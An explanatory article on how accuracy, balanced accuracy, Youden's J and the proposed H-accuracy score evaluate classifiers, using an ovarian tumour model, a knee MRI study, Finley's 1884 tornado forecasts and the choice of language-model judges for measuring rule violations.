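# Why accuracy and balanced accuracy overstate the usefulness of classifiers, and what else a test should measure

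## How accuracy and balanced accuracy are computed

A classifier sorts cases, such as patients, e-mails or chatbot answers, into two or more classes, such as "tumour" and "no tumour" or "spam" and "not spam". It can be a statistical formula, a neural network or a doctor with a checklist. People who build or buy a classifier usually judge it by a single number, most often accuracy, which is the share of test cases it gets right. A frequent alternative is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares it gets right within each class, so that every class counts equally whatever its size.

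In 2019 Federico Cabitza and Andrea Campagner argued that accuracy and balanced accuracy overstate how useful a classifier is in practice, and proposed H-accuracy as a replacement. To judge their argument, we need exact definitions and a real set of results to compute on.

### From a score to four counts

Testing a classifier requires a test set of cases that were not used to build the classifier and whose true class someone has established by other means. For a tumour, that usually means examining the tissue after surgery. When there are two classes, the positive class is the one the classifier is meant to find, such as a disease or a rule violation. The share of cases that belong to the positive class is the prevalence, written π.

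Most classifiers assign a label in two steps, which *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes formally. The model first computes a score for each case, often an estimated probability that the case is positive. It then labels the case "positive" if the score is at or above a threshold, and "negative" otherwise. The threshold can be changed without changing the model. If the scores are probabilities, a threshold of zero labels every case positive. As the threshold rises, more cases switch to "negative", some correctly and some incorrectly, until all of them are negative. Accuracy therefore depends on the threshold and the test set as well as the model.

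Once the labels are fixed, each case falls into one of four groups:

- a true positive (TP) is a positive case with a positive label;
- a false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a negative case with a positive label;
- a true negative (TN) is a negative case with a negative label;
- a false negative (FN), or miss, is a positive case with a negative label.

Accuracy, balanced accuracy and the related measures below all come from these four counts.

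### A worked example: the ADNEX ovarian tumour model

The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation, and doctors outside specialist centres can use it to decide whether to refer a patient to one. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study, transIOTA, tested it on 894 other women recruited between 2015 and 2019, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

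Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, took this test as the running example for a review of 32 performance measures, which *The Lancet Digital Health* later published as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). They applied a decision threshold of 10%, which clinical guidance often recommends: a woman counts as positive if her estimated probability of cancer is 10% or more. The threshold is that low because a missed cancer does more harm than an unnecessarily extensive operation. At 10%, the model produced these counts:

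| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive label | 414 (TP) | 164 (FP) | 578 |
| Negative label | 20 (FN) | 296 (TN) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Two basic measures, sensitivity and specificity, come from the columns. Sensitivity, which machine learning researchers call recall, is the share of positive cases that the classifier labels positive. Specificity is the share of negative cases that the classifier labels negative. Precision, the share of positive labels that are correct, comes from the top row.

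Sensitivity and precision both have the number of true positives as the numerator, so they are easy to confuse. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the model flagged, and precision is the share of flagged women who had cancer. While a woman is waiting for her operation, nobody yet knows whether she has cancer, so precision is closer to what a flagged patient would ask about. Van Calster and colleagues consider precision more clinically relevant for this reason.

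| Measure | Formula | ADNEX at 10% | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (π) | (TP + FN) / all cases | 434 / 894 | 0.485 |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 414 / 434 | 0.954 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 296 / 460 | 0.643 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 414 / 578 | 0.716 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 710 / 894 | 0.794 |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | (0.954 + 0.643) / 2 | 0.799 |
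| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.954 + 0.643 − 1 | 0.597 |

The model missed about one cancer in 22 and raised a false alarm for more than a third of the women with benign tumours. Of its 184 errors, 164 were false alarms. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are both about 0.80, and the difference between them is far smaller than the sampling error. Van Calster and colleagues randomly resampled the 894 women 1,000 times and obtained a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.82 for accuracy and 0.78 to 0.82 for balanced accuracy.

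### Accuracy as a weighted average, and the accuracy paradox

The two figures agree here because the classes happen to be nearly equal in size. To see why that matters, split accuracy into its two parts. The true positives, as a share of all cases, are the prevalence times the sensitivity. The true negatives, as a share of all cases, are the remaining fraction, 1 − π, times the specificity. Hence

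accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

For ADNEX this gives 0.485 × 0.954 + 0.515 × 0.643 = 0.463 + 0.331 = 0.794, as before. Accuracy is thus an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the proportions of positive and negative cases in the test set, which don't depend on the classifier.

When positive cases are rare, accuracy gives nearly all the weight to specificity. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the extreme example of a rule that always answers "negative", on a test set where 1% of cases are positive. Its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so its accuracy is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Such high accuracy for a rule that never finds a positive case is called the accuracy paradox.

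A real classifier can easily have lower accuracy than such a rule. If ADNEX kept its sensitivity and specificity in a group of 10,000 women of whom 100 had cancer, it would find about 95 of the cancers and raise about 3,500 false alarms among the other 9,900 women. Its accuracy would be 0.65, compared with 0.99 for the rule that finds no cancers. This example only illustrates the arithmetic, since both rates would probably shift in a different population.

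A classifier gets TP + TN cases right, while the always-negative rule gets every negative case right, which is TN + FP. The classifier is therefore more accurate only if its true positives outnumber its false positives, which means its precision is above one half. ADNEX met this condition in the test, with 414 true positives and 164 false positives. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be less accurate than the always-negative rule at any prevalence below about 27%.

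The paradox is much older than machine learning. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. From March to May, usually twice a day, he had forecast for each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States whether conditions favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results into one table of 2,803 forecasts:

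| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time. This constant forecast had higher accuracy because Finley's 72 false alarms outnumbered his 28 hits. Yet Finley had correctly forecast more than half of the tornadoes, all of which the constant forecast would have missed. The table became a stock example in the teaching of forecast verification, and CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, works through nine scores on it.

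### Balanced accuracy as the repair

People began using balanced accuracy to fix this. It keeps the two rates but weights each by one half instead of by π and 1 − π, so the score no longer depends on the class mix of the test set. The always-negative rule now scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 at any prevalence, as does a rule that always answers "positive". A rule that labels cases positive at random, with a fixed probability r, has an expected sensitivity of r and an expected specificity of 1 − r, which also average 0.5. In general, any procedure that ignores the case it is classifying has an expected score of 0.5. Finley's forecasts score 0.76 and Gilbert's lazy forecaster scores 0.5, so balanced accuracy ranks them in the order most people would want.

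A line of algebra gives the distance between the two measures:

accuracy − balanced accuracy = (π − ½) × (sensitivity − specificity).

Accuracy minus balanced accuracy equals (prevalence − 0.5) × (sensitivity − specificity). The two measures are therefore equal when the classes are the same size or when the classifier does equally well on both classes. For ADNEX, the factors are −0.015 and 0.310, so the measures differ by less than half a percentage point. For the always-negative rule at 1% prevalence, the factors are −0.49 and −1, so accuracy is 49 percentage points higher than balanced accuracy.

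Youden's J is balanced accuracy on another scale. It equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so a classifier no better than chance scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Because J rises whenever balanced accuracy does, the two measures rank classifiers in the same order, and an argument about one also applies to the other.

The logician and philosopher C. S. Peirce first proposed the formula for J in *Science* in November 1884, during the dispute over Finley's tornado forecasts. In Murphy's reconstruction of his reasoning, Peirce imagined an infallible forecaster who makes a fraction i of the predictions and a random forecaster who makes the rest, announcing a tornado at some fixed rate r. Together they announce a tornado with frequency i + (1 − i) × r when one is coming and (1 − i) × r when none is. The first frequency is the sensitivity, the second is the false alarm rate, and the difference between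 them is exactly i. Since the false alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity, i equals J. For Finley, Peirce got 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. In this sense Finley's record was as good as that of someone who knew the answer 52% of the time and guessed the rest of the time.

Youden (1950) proposed the same formula for medicine in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*. He observed that a test that never errs poses no statistical problem, but that the search for one leaves doctors with a series of partly successful tests. He wanted an objective way to rate these tests and to decide whether two of them really differ in their ability to tell diseased people from healthy ones. The index is named after him in medicine, while meteorologists credit Peirce. In machine learning, the usual reference for balanced accuracy is a 2010 conference paper by Brodersen and colleagues, who recommended it for data with classes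 of unequal size.

Balanced accuracy also extends to more than two classes. It is the share of cases the classifier labels correctly in each class, averaged over the classes. With K classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer is right on one class and wrong on all the others, so it scores 1/K, which is one half for two classes and one fifth for five. In Python, scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score* function computes this average. An optional setting rescales the result so that random performance scores 0. With two classes, the rescaled figure is Youden's J.

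### How often researchers report these measures

Accuracy remains the default in much of the field, despite a paradox published in 1884. Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, ICML (machine learning in general), FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency of computer systems) and CHIL (machine learning in health). They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to determine from each paper's text whether it involved a classifier, what kind, and which measures from a fixed list it reported. They then used a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to review the papers that Haiku had identified as containing two-class classifiers, and checked a handful by hand.

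Among the papers with two-class classifiers, accuracy was reported by 55.8% at ICML, 61.3% at FAccT and 33.6% at CHIL, the health conference. The most common measure at CHIL was AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which 78.8% of the papers there reported. AUC-ROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It needs no threshold, and for ADNEX it is 0.91. Measures used to evaluate the estimated probabilities themselves were rare at all three conferences. Fewer than 15% of papers used the best-known one, the Brier score.

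In the few hand checks, Haiku was reliable on accuracy and AUC-ROC but less reliable on precision and recall, which a paper may mention only in passing. These errors are unlikely to be large enough to change the finding that accuracy is the most common measure at ICML and FAccT. The survey has no figure for balanced accuracy because it was not on Haiku's list of measures, and Haiku may have counted some papers that used it under plain accuracy.

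## The claim that both scores overstate usefulness, and the H-accuracy score

Balanced accuracy corrects one fault of accuracy, its dependence on the class mix of the test set. In *Who wants accurate models?*, Cabitza and Campagner (2019) argued that both scores still make software that advises doctors on diagnoses look better than it is, though balanced accuracy does so to a lesser extent. Regulators have to certify such software, and medical researchers mostly describe it by its accuracy.

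### The argument in four steps

Their argument can be laid out like this:

1. Software that advises an expert is useful to the extent that it is right about the class its user most needs to get right, right for some better reason than luck, and right on the cases where the expert needs help.
2. Neither accuracy nor balanced accuracy takes any of this into account.
3. A score that does take it into account comes out lower.
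4. So accuracy and balanced accuracy overstate how useful the software is.

Cabitza and Campagner do not state step 3 explicitly, but step 4 depends on it. Leaving something out can make an estimate too high or too low, as when an estimate of a household's wealth omits its debts or its savings.

Step 2 follows from the definitions. Neither score lets the user choose how to weight the classes. Within a class, both count every right answer the same, whether the model gave the true class a score of 0.51 or 0.99, and whether any medical student could have answered or only the best specialist.

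Support for step 1 comes partly from research on how experts make decisions at work. An unsure doctor usually looks for more evidence, asks a colleague or waits, rather than guessing. A classifier that labels every case does none of these things, and its user often cannot tell which labels rested on a score barely above one half. Cabitza and Campagner consider a correct label based on such a score closer to a lucky guess than to knowledge.

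Difficulty matters because doctors have little use for advice on easy cases. They will not ask for it, or will overrule it if it is wrong. On hard cases even experts want confirmation, so good advice can change their decision and bad advice can mislead them. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system one believes to be reliable, increases this danger, because high accuracy on easy cases strengthens that belief. Cabitza and Campagner cite a rule of thumb that about 80% of the patients an experienced doctor sees have conditions that are fairly easy to diagnose. A classifier that got all of those right and tossed a coin on the rest would have an accuracy of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, but it would not help that doctor.

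### The formula

H-accuracy gives each test case a credit between 0 and 1, averages the credits within each class so that harder cases weigh more, and then averages the classes with weights that the user chooses:

H-accuracy = sum over classes of [ p × (sum of d × σ) / (sum of d) ]

The two inner sums run over the test cases that truly belong to the class. The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the priority of the class. The priorities of all the classes add up to 1.
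- d is the difficulty of the case, between 0 and 1. Only relative difficulty matters, because the formula divides by the sum of d over the class.
- σ is the credit for the case. It depends on s, the score the model gave to the true class, and on a confidence threshold τ.

The credit σ is 0 if the label is wrong, meaning that some other class had a higher score. If the label is right, σ is 1 when s is above τ. Otherwise σ = (s − 1/K) / (τ − 1/K), where K is the number of classes, and it rises linearly from 0 to 1. With two classes and τ = 0.75, a right answer gets no credit at a score of 0.5, 0.4 at a score of 0.6, and full credit at 0.75 or above.

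In an invented example, two of six knee scans show a torn ligament (the positive class) and four are healthy. Easy cases have a difficulty of ½ and hard cases a difficulty of 1.

| Case | True class | Score for true class | Label | d | σ at τ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | torn | 0.90 | right | ½ | 1 |
| B | torn | 0.60 | right | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | healthy | 0.95 | right | ½ | 1 |
| D | healthy | 0.80 | right | ½ | 1 |
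| E | healthy | 0.70 | right | ½ | 0.8 |
| F | healthy | 0.30 | wrong | 1 | 0 |

The classifier got five of the six right, so its accuracy is 0.83. Its sensitivity is 2/2 and its specificity 3/4, so its balanced accuracy is 0.875. For H-accuracy, start with the weighted credit in each class:

- torn: (½ × 1 + 1 × 0.4) / (½ + 1) = 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.60
- healthy: (½ × 1 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8 + 1 × 0) / (½ + ½ + ½ + 1) = 1.4 / 2.5 = 0.56

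If missing a tear matters more to the user, they might give the torn class a priority of 0.75 and the healthy class 0.25. H-accuracy is then 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.56 = 0.59.

With neutral settings, the formula reduces to balanced accuracy. When τ is 1/K, every right answer earns full credit. If all cases have the same d, it cancels, leaving the share of right answers in each class. If all classes also have the same priority, the result is the plain average of those shares, here (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875. Cabitza and Campagner prove this equivalence for any number of classes. If the priorities instead match the class shares in the test set, the result is ordinary accuracy, here 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.83. If the positive class has all the priority, the result is sensitivity.

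They also name three scores that each use one term and keep the others neutral. In the example, "confident accuracy", with τ = 0.75, is 0.70. "Practical accuracy", which uses the difficulty weights, is 0.80. "Prioritized accuracy" is 0.94 if the torn class has a priority of 0.75, and 0.81 if the priority is 0.25.

The formula assumes that the classifier picks the class with the highest score, which for two classes means a decision threshold of 50%. Some uses need a different threshold. At its 10% threshold, ADNEX correctly flags a woman with cancer whose estimated probability of cancer is 20%, but it would earn no credit here because "benign" had the higher score. For such uses, Cabitza and Campagner define a different credit function that makes H-accuracy a rescaled form of net benefit, a measure of the value of the resulting decisions.

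### What 31 doctors wanted from a diagnostic aid

The formula needs values for p, d and τ, and Cabitza and Campagner looked for them at the Galeazzi orthopaedic hospital in Milan. First, they surveyed 31 doctors there with an online questionnaire. On average, the doctors wanted an accuracy of at least 93.8% to consider a diagnostic aid useful (95% confidence interval 92.4% to 95.3%). They would accept almost ten percentage points less for software that predicts how patients will fare.

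A minimum of this kind means little unless the share of patients with the disease is also specified, since the always-negative rule would meet it wherever that share is below 6%. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues themselves later called the common ways of setting such a minimum "fraught with many conceptual and practical troubles" in *All you need is higher accuracy?* (2020), a paper about a small survey of doctors.

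The questionnaire also asked the doctors which kind of aid they would prefer. One tuned for specificity was chosen by 37%, one tuned for sensitivity by another 37%, and a balanced one by only 11%. Cabitza and Campagner take this as a reason to include class priorities in the score.

The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. The question presented the balanced aid as less accurate than the others, so some doctors may have rejected it for its lower accuracy rather than its balance. The percentages fit 10, 10 and 3 answers out of 27, but no whole numbers out of 31, so four doctors apparently skipped the question. The doctors also said only which way they leaned, not how strongly, and the authors chose the weights of 0.75 and 0.25 that represent a clear preference in the paper. Since equal numbers leaned each way, the group's answers as a whole give no reason to move the weights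 away from one half.

### The knee MRI study

For the other terms, Cabitza and Campagner asked 13 radiologists from the same hospital to read 417 examinations from MRNet, a public set of 1,370 knee MRI examinations from Stanford University Medical Center. The sample had nearly equal numbers of normal and abnormal knees. The radiologists judged whether each knee had a torn anterior cruciate ligament and whether it had a torn meniscus. They also rated their confidence and the difficulty of the case.

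The radiologists rated each case from 1 to 4 by the least specialized group in which a large majority could solve it: non-specialist doctors (1), doctors training as specialists (2), radiologists (3), or radiologists who specialize further, for instance in orthopaedic MRI (4). They didn't use a scale from "very easy" to "very difficult" because the ratings would have depended too much on each reader's own skill.

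Cabitza and Campagner had trained the classifier, a neural network, on other MRNet examinations. On the 417 test cases it told normal from abnormal knees with an accuracy of 0.84 and an AUC-ROC of 0.89. Stanford's own network for MRNet had 0.85 and 0.91. The radiologists' accuracy ranged from 0.78 to 0.86, with a mean of 0.82, so none of them reached the 93.8% accuracy that their colleagues required of a machine. However, they were working from reduced images on ordinary monitors and knew that no patient depended on the answer. The paper warns against treating the figures as a contest between radiologists and software.

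The values of τ came from the radiologists' confidence ratings. For example, about half of their right answers had a confidence of 0.75 or more, and the most confident quarter had 0.8 or more. For one of the scores, the priorities came from the radiologists' results. Their average specificity was slightly higher than their average sensitivity. Cabitza and Campagner took this as a slight preference for getting healthy knees right, so they set the priorities at 0.52 for normal and 0.48 for abnormal. The graded version of the difficulty weights gave hard cases, about a third of the total, a weight of 1 and the others ½. The all-or-nothing version gave 1 to cases with an average difficulty rating above 2.75, roughly half of all cases, and 0 to the rest.

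| Score for the same network on the same 417 cases | Value |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.84 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.84 |
| Priority of 0.25 for abnormal knees | 0.85 |
| Priority of 0.75 for abnormal knees | 0.83 |
| Confidence threshold τ = 0.6 | 0.82 |
| Confidence threshold τ = 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Confidence threshold τ = 0.8 | 0.77 |
| Confidence threshold τ = 1 | 0.69 |
| Graded difficulty weights | 0.77 |
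| All-or-nothing difficulty weights | 0.73 |
| Combined: τ = 0.75, priority 0.48, difficulty weights | 0.76 |

### Which of the drops are findings

Eight of the nine variants are below 0.84, which Cabitza and Campagner present as confirmation that accuracy overestimates the network's real performance. But some of those drops would have appeared with almost any classifier.

The confidence term can never raise the score, because a wrong answer earns 0 at every τ and a right answer earns at most 1, which is what it earns in balanced accuracy. The fall from 0.82 to 0.69 is therefore no evidence either way on whether step 3 of the argument is true, and the study's only finding here is the size of the fall. At τ = 1 a right answer earns 2s − 1, and the network kept 0.69 of a possible 0.84, or about 82% of the credit, so its average score on the cases it got right was about 0.91. It lost 15 percentage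 points for being, on average, 91% sure of correct answers. Whether 91% was too low depends on how often the network is right when it is that sure, and the penalty does not depend on that.

The priority term can raise or lower the score. With two classes, it gives a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so if one set of weights puts the score below balanced accuracy, swapping them puts it the same distance above. Here the two scores are 0.83 and 0.85, which imply a sensitivity of about 0.82 and a specificity of about 0.86. The higher score reflects the network's slightly better performance on normal knees. The paper attributes it to a slight surplus of normal knees in the sample, but class sizes don't affect this term. With about 200 cases in each class, the four-point gap between sensitivity and specificity could easily be due to chance.

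The difficulty term lowers the score only if the classifier does worse on hard cases. In the invented example, suppose a second classifier also makes one mistake, but on the easy healthy case D instead of the hard case F. Its accuracy (0.83) and balanced accuracy (0.875) are the same as the first classifier's, but its practical accuracy is (1 + 2/2.5) / 2 = 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the first. So difficulty weights can raise a score above balanced accuracy and can separate classifiers that have the same accuracy.

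The difficulty scores are therefore a real finding for the knee network, and the strongest evidence in the study. Under all-or-nothing weights the easy cases drop out, so 0.73 is the balanced accuracy on the harder half of the knees. For the overall figure to be 0.84, the network must have been right on about 95% of the easier half. A gap of 22 points between two groups of about 200 cases is far too wide to be chance. If the graded weights were ½ and 1, the network was right on nearly all of the easier two thirds but only about 56% of the hardest third, which is close to guessing, give or take a few points for rounding.

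The combined score of 0.76 doesn't fit the other figures. At τ = 0.75, the confidence penalty lowered the score by 6 points when all cases counted equally. Under the graded weights, an easy case keeps three quarters of its former influence and a hard case gains some, so the penalty should still lower the score by at least 4 or 5 points. Subtracting that from 0.77 leaves about 0.73 at most, and a priority of 0.48 is too close to one half to make up the difference. Perhaps the combined score used other difficulty weights, since the paper describes the graded scale as having two levels in one place and four in another.

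### What "overstate" can mean

In its weakest sense, the claim is that another formula gives lower scores. That is true, and for the confidence term it is true by construction. But lower scores aren't better just because they are lower, since halving every accuracy figure would also lower them.

In a more substantial sense, accuracy overstates usefulness when it leads readers to expect too much. A radiologist who reads "84%" and then consults the network only about the harder half of her cases will find it right about 73% of the time. A hospital that ran the network on every knee, with a mix of cases similar to the test's, would get roughly 84%. So whether accuracy overstates usefulness depends on which cases people bring to the software. The radiologist doesn't need a new formula, because plain accuracy on the harder half would give her the figure she needs and is easier to understand than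 a weighted score.

Cabitza, Campagner, Albano and colleagues (2020), in *The Elephant in the Machine*, described another way accuracy can be too high, again using the 13 radiologists' labels for MRNet. Developers treat the reference labels in a test set as correct, but the experts who supply them make mistakes. Cabitza and colleagues estimated that if only 85% of the labels are correct, a model that agrees with 98% of them is right about 83% of the time. H-accuracy does not correct for these mistakes, because it assumes the true class of every case is known.

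Step 4 is about usefulness, which neither study in the 2019 paper measured. No doctor saw the network's advice, so nobody knows whether it would have improved diagnosis in hard or easy knee cases. The paper also tests only one network, so it cannot show that a buyer who used H-accuracy would choose a different product, let alone a better one.

Another limit is that MRNet is a low-resolution data set, according to a conference paper on the same readings (Campagner, Messina and colleagues, 2020). The poor images probably made the cases seem harder than they would in a clinic. Cabitza and Campagner expect that this raised all the ratings without changing their order much, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also report the scores in the table without confidence intervals.

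The formula's flexibility makes it less suited to one of its purposes, comparing products fairly. Cabitza and Campagner wanted the medical community to settle on a few summary measures, "ideally a single measure", for such comparisons. But the same network on the same knees has an H-accuracy anywhere from 0.69 to 0.85, depending on the settings. Two manufacturers' figures would be comparable only if both had used the same p and τ and rated difficulty in the same way. The ratings also take a lot of work, since thirteen radiologists reading 417 examinations each makes 5,421 readings for one test set.

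### What became of the score

A short version, *H-Accuracy, an alternative metric to assess classification models in medicine* (Campagner, Sconfienza and Cabitza, 2020), appeared in a conference volume the next year and called the score a "more conservative" alternative to accuracy. The university's repository lists seven Scopus citations for this paper. In *How accurate do you want it?*, Sternini, Ravizza and Cabitza (2020) knew of no other accuracy measure that weights mistakes by the complexity of the cases, but acknowledged that the method "has not yet found widespread application". No group outside the authors' circle appears to have adopted the score since.

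The same group later moved from H-accuracy to other measures that also use experts' judgements of individual cases. In *Weighted Utility*, Campagner, Conte and Cabitza (2021) proposed a score that weights test cases by how relevant and how risky users judge them to be, and showed that it generalizes net benefit. In *Decisions are not all equal*, Campagner, Sternini and Cabitza (2022) developed the score further, using the hesitation that raters report when they label a case. They found that optimizing a model for weighted utility rather than another measure raised its AUC-ROC from 0.862 to 0.895, and from 0.85 to 0.92 on the cases that raters found more complex.

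Their opinion of accuracy grew harsher. *To Err is (only) Human* (Cabitza, Campagner and Datteri, 2021) called it "a meaningless construct" for software that people use as a tool for interpreting cases. *A Question of Trust* (Campagner, Angius and Cabitza, 2023) still recommended balanced accuracy in its rescaled form, Youden's J, which came first in a list of little-used alternatives to accuracy that did not include H-accuracy.

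Cabitza returned to the subject in June 2026 in a journal editorial with Jurman and other colleagues, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*. They object to accuracy and balanced accuracy mainly because both can change sharply from one clinical setting to another. They ask researchers to report net benefit at thresholds that matter to doctors, check whether estimated probabilities match observed frequencies, give confidence intervals, and test models on independently collected data. They do not mention H-accuracy.

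## Rare classes: what balanced accuracy repairs and what it hides

Balanced accuracy does not depend on how common each class is. This is an advantage when people use a classifier to measure how often something happens, but a serious drawback when they have to act on each label.

### Choosing a judge to compare AI models

The best argument for balanced accuracy comes from testing AI models. Developers may want to know, for example, how often a model's answers break a safety rule and whether a new version breaks it less often. Reading every answer by hand costs too much, so they often use another language model, called a judge, to label each answer "violation" or "no violation". The measured frequency is the share of answers labeled "violation". To choose a judge, developers try several on a golden set, which is a set of answers whose correct labels are already known.

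Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, asked which measure should decide between the judges. The team works at Meta and presented the paper in March 2026 at EACL, a conference on computational linguistics. Their answer rests on a short derivation. Suppose that a share x of a model's answers are violations. The judge flags these at a rate equal to its sensitivity. It also flags some of the harmless answers, at its false positive rate, which is 1 minus its specificity. The measured frequency y is then

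y = sensitivity × x + false positive rate × (1 − x)

which rearranges to

y = false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × x.

Now let the same judge label the answers of two models. The first term is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract one frequency from the other:

difference in y = (sensitivity − false positive rate) × difference in x.

The factor in brackets is Youden's J. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 has a J of 0.80. If two models break the rule in 4% and 8% of their answers, this judge will flag about 13.2% and 16.4%. Both figures are far too high, but the order is right, and the true gap of 4 points shrinks only to 3.2. With a J of 0.20, the gap would shrink to 0.8 points, which sampling noise could easily hide. With a negative J, the order of the two models would be reversed. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy also has the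 highest J, so it preserves the most of any true difference.

Accuracy, precision and F1 lack this property because they depend on the class mix of the golden set, which usually contains few violations. F1 combines precision and sensitivity as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which leaves out true negatives. For the judge in the example, F1 is 0.90 on a golden set that is half violations and 0.15 on one with 1% violations. Collot and colleagues also object that precision and F1 change if "no violation" becomes the positive class, whereas balanced accuracy stays the same.

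To find out how much the choice of measure matters, they simulated 100,000 scenarios. Each had five models, which broke the rule in 1% to 50% of their answers, and three candidate judges with random error rates. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. They then counted how often each measure, computed on a golden set, would have led them to choose that judge.

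| Measure used to choose the judge | Best judge chosen | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 (mean of the F1 scores of the two classes) | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Picking a judge at random would succeed about a third of the time. The advantage of balanced accuracy over accuracy grew as violations in the golden set became rarer. The loss from choosing by accuracy was more than twice as large when 0.5% to 5% of the golden set were violations as when 30% to 70% were, while the loss from choosing by balanced accuracy was only slightly larger. Labelling more than one or two thousand answers brought little further improvement with any of the measures.

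These margins probably exaggerate what a real team would gain. The simulation drew sensitivity and false positive rate independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of all judges were worse than chance, and seven in eight scenarios included at least one such judge. A team choosing between capable language models will rarely have a candidate that bad. The paper's main text reports sample sizes of 200 answers per model and 800 in the golden set, but its appendix reports 2,000 of each for the same results. The derivation does not depend on the simulation settings or the sample sizes.

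### When the argument for judges holds

The derivation requires the judge to have the same error rates on every model in the comparison. Collot and colleagues state this assumption and note that it may not hold, because judges tend to favour their own answers and those of related models.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where a judge ranked two models in the wrong order. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, judged whether each answer was correct. With correct answers as the positive class, the judge's J was 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's labels put it 11.5 points behind. When the judge's error rates differ between models, the false positive rates no longer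 cancel, and the measured difference in accuracy can have the wrong sign. A single J for both models combined would not have revealed this, so Fiedler advises developers to report J for each model, and the difference between the two values with a confidence interval.

Such variation is common. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found that judges' sensitivity and specificity varied substantially with the judge and the models it compared. The 90% confidence intervals based on the raw labels almost always contained the true value for some combinations of judge and models, and never did for others.

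A developer who knows a judge's error rates can also correct the measured frequency. Solving the first equation for x gives

x = (y − false positive rate) / J.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For the judge with a J of 0.80, a measured 13.2% becomes (0.132 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 4%, the true figure. To estimate the judge's error rates, people must label a sample of answers. If those rates come from the wrong model, the correction can make the result worse. In Fiedler's biology test, applying one set of error rates to both models widened Gemma 3's deficit from 11.5 points to 21.8.

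The correction changes what J is good for. A low J no longer shrinks the difference between two models, because dividing by J restores it, but the same division magnifies the random error. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected frequency. If the error rates are known exactly, it is

y × (1 − y) / (n × J²),

where n is the number of answers the judge has labelled. J is therefore only one of two things that determine the noise. The other is y × (1 − y), and when violations are rare, a judge with many false alarms has a much larger y than a judge with few. Consider two invented judges, and two models that break a rule in 1% and 2% of their answers:

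| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.845 |
| Youden's J | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Measured frequencies | 10.8% and 11.6% | 1.7% and 2.4% |
| Answers per model before the gap equals two standard errors | about 12,400 | about 3,300 |

Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy and preserves more of the gap, but its false alarms add so much noise that detecting the gap takes almost four times as many answers. Correcting the frequencies does not change this comparison, because the correction divides the gap and the noise by the same J. So for rare behaviour, balanced accuracy can favour the worse judge even for the task Collot and colleagues recommend it for. Their simulation would rarely have shown this, because its models broke the rule in about a quarter of their answers on average. When they studied rarity,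 they varied the share of violations in the golden set, not in the models' answers.

### When each label triggers an action

A developer comparing two models can tolerate false alarms that affect both equally. A doctor, a moderator or a police officer has to do something about each alarm, and needs to know how many of them are true. That share is the precision, and it depends heavily on prevalence. The next table applies a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 to 10,000 cases:

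| Prevalence | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 0.90 |
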